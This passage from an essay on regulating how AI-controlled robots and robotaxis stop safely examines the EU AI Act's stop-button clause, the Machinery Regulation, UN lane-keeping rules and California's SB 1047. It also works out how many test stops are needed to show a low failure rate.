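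Average crash rates can also mislead. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo maintains that its cars crash far less than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Both could be correct, because a car with a good record over all roads can still be dangerous in construction zones. Whether to stop freeway rides depends on the risk in those zones and on how passengers would travel instead.

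### Stopping too late

An operator who knows that a stop will be disruptive may delay it until the harm has already happened. In San Francisco, firefighters met the first obstructing car at about 2:20 p.m., but Waymo did not suspend its service until 5:55 p.m. Reported incidents peaked after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. The delay is weak evidence of reluctance, because the city's filing does not explain it and Waymo may have been slow to see how bad things were.

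Applying the formula one moment at a time can encourage delay. Before the robot lifts the patient, the harm from stopping might be only 1, because he can wait in bed for a nurse, and the break-even chance of a fault is 1.8%. Once he is in the air, the break-even chance is 60%. A nurse who thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault should therefore refuse to let the lift begin, but if she hesitates for a minute and he is already in the air, she should let it finish. People need to make the comparison before each step that makes stopping more harmful.

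One remedy is a trigger that requires no judgement at the time, such as a limit on the force on the patient's arm. It will sometimes stop a lift that should have continued. If that happens once in 10,000 lifts, it adds about 0.003 to the expected harm of each lift. Suppose that, equally often, the trigger catches a fault that the nurse would have caught too late. If the fault would have caused a harm of 50, catching it reduces the expected harm by 0.002 per lift, which is less than the false alarms add. If it would have caused a harm of 10,000, the reduction is about 1 per lift.

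## What a law can require in advance

Legislators have to write rules for robots that don't exist yet, in buildings nobody has inspected, so they can't judge a stop by the particular patient, as a nurse can. The European Union sets such rules in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and in July 2026 it changed how the two laws apply together.

### The stopping rules in EU law

*Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state (current text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Because the Act does not define "safe state", the requirement is a criterion rather than a named state or a rule. The Act leaves open whether the phrase refers to the software, the machine or the room, how long the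 state has to last and how often a stop may fail.

Read literally, the stop-button clause also leaves out people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. It concerns systems supplied to a "deployer", and the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces excludes such users. The clause therefore applies to a care home's lifting robot but not to a robot in a parent's kitchen. The article's general requirement that people can effectively oversee the system has no such exception, and a court might decide that it implies a workable stop.

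The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

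The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the change, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. In the requirement on stopping, the Commission can either copy the phrase "safe state" or write something more exact. Medical devices stay under Article 14, so the duties for a robot that lifts patients could be worded differently from those for one that lifts crates.

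Under the Omnibus, AI that serves only automation or convenience does not count as a safety component, but the European Union added that AI does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. This should cover the controller of a robot that carries hot oil, even if the manufacturer argues that a cooking robot only provides convenience and its controller is therefore not high-risk. High-risk status also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment before sale.

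Standards will probably settle much of what "safe state" means in practice, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on "safe state transition" and on disregarding, overriding and reversing an AI's output. These four clauses take up about two pages. Others deal with the time people have to react, with overload, and with cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Waymo's remote staff had these problems during the San Francisco power cut. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

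BSI, the British standards body, says on its page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft is not specific to any sector. A clause that has to suit both exam-marking software and a lifting robot is unlikely to help anyone decide where a robot should put down a pan. The draft could still matter a great deal for robots, because manufacturers may rely on recognised standards under the AI Act until machinery has AI standards of its own. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that no such machinery standards are available yet.

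### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Besides an emergency stop, the regulation requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to a complete standstill and then cuts power to the motors. A humanoid that followed this sequence would fall over. The regulation does allow a machine to keep its motors powered after an "operational stop" if something monitors and maintains the standstill, and a balancing robot might qualify. It also requires a means of anchorage for any machine whose shape does not make it stable enough, which makes sense for a tall press but is hard to apply to a walking robot.

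The regulation sets these stopping rules aside for travel. A self-propelled machine must instead be able to slow down, stop and stay put safely under every load, speed, ground condition and gradient that its manufacturer allows for. Engineers can test this context-dependent requirement because they can measure each condition. The regulation has no comparable list for what a robot is holding or who is standing next to it.

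Its rules on remote supervision are more relevant to the problem of the pan. The remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state". The rules therefore allow for a machine that has to move to become safe. But the supervisor may give these commands only while able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work. If steam covers the kitchen robot's cameras, then on a literal reading the supervisor cannot remotely stop the robot or have it move the oil.

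The machine must also be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A manufacturer could meet that requirement by making every robot halt when it loses its connection, as Baidu's taxis apparently did in Wuhan. Another provision requires that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot could satisfy both requirements by finishing a short, stored stopping plan before it shuts down, but only if regulators accept that carrying out this plan does not count as operating.

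Another provision bars control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" from making a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". How much this limits general-purpose controllers depends on how broadly a task can be defined. If a task has to be as narrow as ironing a shirt, the manufacturer must list what the robot does, and a general-purpose robot loses most of its appeal. The provision excludes very little if "housework" counts as a defined task. It is also debatable whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is self-evolving.

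### Rules for cars, humanoids and large AI models

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, shows that a law can specify in advance how a system should stop if the setting is narrow. When the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" after ten seconds. It slows to a standstill in its lane, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 163 m. The regulation confined the system to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so the rule had to cover few situations. The newer UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving more broadly and uses the looser "mitigated risk condition", as one would expect from premise 2.

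The International Organization for Standardization has been preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, such as humanoids. Ding and colleagues found in 2026 that no dedicated standard for humanoids was in place yet. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. ISO 25785-1 could settle how a robot should stay on its feet after a stop command, which is the part of the problem most likely to carry over from one task to another. Because it is an industrial standard, it would help less in homes, where a robot may be working near children or hot oil.

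California's SB 1047 would have regulated the AI model instead of the machine. The state legislature passed the bill in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them.

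That duty concerns computation, so if a household robot depended on such a model in a data centre, the developer could have complied by switching off the model while the robot was halfway across the kitchen with the pan. The bill did require developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, so its drafters knew that a shutdown can do harm, but it set no standard for the physical situation after a shutdown. Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was in use in a high-risk setting. His objection is sound for stopping robots, because the danger of a shutdown depends much more on the setting than on the cost of training the model.

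### Five forms of mandate

The Commission needs wording for machines by August 2028, and other legislators will face the same choice. A law could require any of the following.

| What the law requires | Who bears most of the burden | How to comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| A way to cut the power | Whoever presses the button, and people near the robot | Fit a switch that nobody dares to use |
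| A named safe state | Users whose tasks the state does not suit | Name a state that the robot always reaches, such as frozen |
| A tested rate of safe stops | The manufacturer, especially a small one | Test easy tasks at calm moments and report the average |
| A documented stop plan for each class of task | The staff who write the plans and the officials who read them | Write "moves the load to a safe place" in every plan |
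| Permission to work only where someone has shown a safe stop | The manufacturer, and people who lose the robot's help | Put the limits in the manual but not in the robot |

**The law can require a way to cut the power.** The argument does not affect this duty, because the duty does not require the result to be safe. Any manufacturer can meet it with the same kind of switches that factories use, and an inspector can check it in minutes. It protects people when almost any stop is better than carrying on, as with the robot dog that was looking for crowds. It does not help in the pan example. The law should refer specifically to the power that reaches the motors, because if it requires only that someone be able to shut down "the AI system", a manufacturer could switch off a remote server while the robot finishes the last commands it received.

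A law can name a specific safe state for machines with a narrow job, such as the lane-keeping car. For an open-ended robot, any state the law names will be wrong for either the iron or the lid on the burning pan. Naming a state can also block better designs. A law that fixed "power off" as the safe state for all robots would bar engineers from using a balanced standstill for a humanoid.

A law could require a tested rate of safe stops, such as no more than one failure in 1,000. This could be useful even if the argument's conclusion is true, because manufacturers would not have to assure a safe end every time. The regulator would have to specify which tasks to interrupt, when to interrupt them, and what counts as a failure. If the definition of failure covers only the robot's body, as in Sun and colleagues' simulations, a dropped load will not count.

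The EU already sets detailed testing requirements for some products other than AI. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the EU's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople carry them out, what they record and the thresholds a product has to exceed. But a diagnostic test does only one job, so regulators know which experiments are relevant.

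A law can require **a documented stop plan for each class of task**. People can check such a plan in advance, which answers much of premises 4 and 5. Some tasks may belong to no class, so the law also needs a default for them, such as refusing. A plan is useful only if a stop could prove it wrong. A stop could disprove "Within 20 seconds the pan is on the marked mat, and it has never tilted more than 10 degrees", but "The robot ends in a safe state" is too vague because it fits almost any outcome that nobody complains about. An inspector can choose a plan at random, press the stop button at a random moment and compare the result with the plan.

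A law could accept the argument's conclusion and allow a robot to do only those tasks that someone has shown can be safely interrupted. A robot could not lift a frail man by itself, for example, unless someone had shown a safe way to stop partway through. These limits have to be built into the machine, because owners who have never read the manual will ask for things it rules out, such as fried chips. The AI Act already makes it harder for suppliers to rely on exclusions in a manual, because a system's "intended purpose" includes what the supplier says in its promotional material. A company that advertises a cooking robot therefore cannot easily claim that hot oil was outside its purpose.

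Some of the people harmed by this last form are people who needed the robot. Suppose a frail man falls in 20 of every 10,000 attempts to stand up alone, and in 2 when a robot steadies him. If interrupted lifts add one more fall, the total with the robot is 3. A ban would cause 17 more falls in order to prevent one kind of accident. These numbers are invented, but a regulator who refuses permission should have real ones, including how often a human carer would be there instead.

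### How many stops a test takes

A regulator who asks for a tested rate, or for proof that a stop works, has to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose that each stop fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n stops is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a manufacturer needs enough stops that a robot at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

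0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The test therefore takes 2,995 stops without a failure. If the robot has 40 classes of task and the regulator wants the same confidence for each class separately, the test takes 40 × 2,995 = 119,800 such stops.

A large company could manage that many stops. At five minutes per stop, including the time to reset the room, the tests would take about 10,000 hours, or six weeks for ten robots working day and night. A start-up with two robots would need about seven months. Software updates are a greater difficulty, because a new version may stop the robot differently. A company that updates its robots every month would never finish testing one version before it released the next. It could avoid repeating the tests only if it could show that an update left the fallback and its inputs unchanged. This is a practical reason to keep the fallback separate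 from the main controller.

Combining the classes requires far fewer test stops, but it can hide a high failure rate in a dangerous class. If a manufacturer spreads 2,995 stops evenly over 40 classes, each class gets about 75, and 75 stops without a failure show only that the rate for that class is below about 3.9%. Suppose the robot fails in 3% of stops while carrying hot oil and never fails at anything else. Its average failure rate across all classes is 0.075%, so it meets a 0.1% limit on the average even though it spills oil in about one of every 33 stops while carrying it. A sensible rule would test the dangerous classes separately and combine the harmless ones.

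Requiring zero failures also means that good robots often fail the test. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.02%, five times better than the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 2,995 stops without a failure. For an even chance of passing all 40 tests, its failure rate would have to be about one in 173,000. The regulator can reduce this problem by using a longer test of about 6,300 stops and allowing up to two failures, which keeps the confidence at 95% and lets the same robot pass a single test 87% of the time. The manufacturer has to choose the length of the test beforehand, because otherwise it could keep testing until the results met the limit by chance.

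Nobody has a final list of task classes for an open-ended robot, so the figure of 40 is arbitrary. "Carrying a hot liquid" might be one class or several, depending on whether the floor is wet and whether a child is in the room. Because one task can leave duties that still apply during the next, the regulator might also want to test every ordered pair of 40 tasks, including repeats, which would mean 1,600 pairs and about 4.8 million stops. An owner could still make a new request that none of those pairs covers.

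Instead of using the list, the manufacturer could draw tasks at random from what owners actually ask for. The result would hold only for that mix of requests, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the test as people found new uses for the robot. Simulation makes it easy to test many stops, but the G1 experiments show how much a result can depend on ordinary conditions such as floor grip. Pouget and Zuhdi argue more generally that it is difficult to anticipate from testing how machine learning will behave in new situations. They observe that Waymo and Cruise each had unacceptable accidents even after more than a million miles of evaluation.

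Robots in use could supply the missing evidence. By August 2028 the Machinery Regulation has to reflect the AI Act's requirements for monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. If 1,000 robots each stop once a week, they make 52,000 stops a year, and a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 52 failures. However, collecting evidence this way would make families the test subjects. A regulator could reduce the risk by first permitting only tasks in which a bad stop does little harm, such as folding clothes, and adding others as evidence comes in. But even thousands of safe stops while folding clothes would provide almost no evidence about tasks involving oil, so each dangerous class of task would still need supervised tests before home use.

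### Whether a stop duty is empty

Critics can object that a duty to stop safely is either trivial or impossible for an open-ended robot. Every manufacturer can add a button without making anyone safer, but none can guarantee that pressing it will always end well. A regulator will probably not ban the product, so the duty becomes paperwork. It may even do harm, because a parent who believes the button makes the robot safe is more likely to let it carry the oil.

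The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives this objection some support. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet a safety objective, the machine has to approach that objective as far as possible. A company could argue that nobody yet knows how to make a robot put down hot oil reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that its robot, which freezes instead, is as close as anyone can get.

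Standards may not close this gap soon. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that European standards need objectively verifiable requirements, but many AI standards focus on management processes and human control and are vague about technical detail. The software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because AI functions are hard to verify piece by piece, so it gives little guidance to a manufacturer that uses AI anyway. Pouget and Zuhdi wrote in March 2024, before the draft on human oversight, but a sector-neutral clause on safe states has the weakness they describe.

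Defenders of a stop duty can reply that how stoppable a robot is depends on its designers' choices. A wheeled base with brakes in the arms can lose power without falling, and a robot that comes with a heat-proof mat has somewhere to put the pan. Customers can see what a robot does but rarely see how it stops, so without a legal duty a company has little commercial reason to spend money on making its robots easier to stop. A legal duty means engineers have to consider how the robot will stop before they choose its body and sensors.

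The wording of the Machinery Regulation also supports this side. Manufacturers have to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains. A company that sells a humanoid labelled "may fall when stopped" should therefore expect an inspector to ask why the job needs a robot with legs. Emergency stops may back up other safeguards but not replace them, so a robot that can freeze in an emergency must still keep its distance from the child. The phrase "as far as possible" also becomes more demanding over time, because once one manufacturer's robot can reliably put the pan down, it is much harder for competitors to say that freezing is the best anyone can do.

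Neither side can point to results, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply. The answer probably depends on how the duty is written. The critics are largely right about a rule that only refers to a "safe state", because it rewards a manufacturer for describing its stops favourably. A rule that permits a dangerous task only after the manufacturer has demonstrated a safe way to interrupt it gives a better incentive. The manufacturer may then advertise and sell that task, and so can recover some of what it spent on the fallback.

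A workable law could combine several of the five forms. Every robot would have a power cut that doesn't depend on software. For tasks that involve a listed hazard, such as great heat, a blade or a person's weight, the robot could begin only with a stop plan that had passed tests at moments an inspector chose. Other tasks could rely on a default such as freezing, with a limit on its overall failure rate. The argument would still apply to hazards missing from the list and to robots that fail to recognise a listed one, so a manufacturer could report which stops it had tested and how often they had failed, but could not promise that every stop would end safely.

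Such a law would need to cover the stop button, because the robot would now have two kinds of stop. A parent who sees the robot heading for the glass hob wants it to put the pan down somewhere else, but a parent whose robot is attacking someone wants the power off. The Machinery Regulation requires safety controls that people can operate without hesitation or ambiguity, and two similar red buttons would not meet that requirement. One solution is a single button that starts the planned stop when pressed and cuts the power if held down. Designers would have to test it with frightened people as well as with engineers who know how it works.

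Regulators would also need to see what happens after people press the stop button. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the decisions of their safety software and to keep it for a year. But the records are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so the public would learn no more from them than San Francisco's officials could learn about Waymo's stops. The Commission could instead require manufacturers to publish how many stops their robots made in each class of task, and any injuries involved. Buyers could then compare how well robots stop, and regulators could see which dangerous tasks had too few recorded stops to justify permitting robots to do them.
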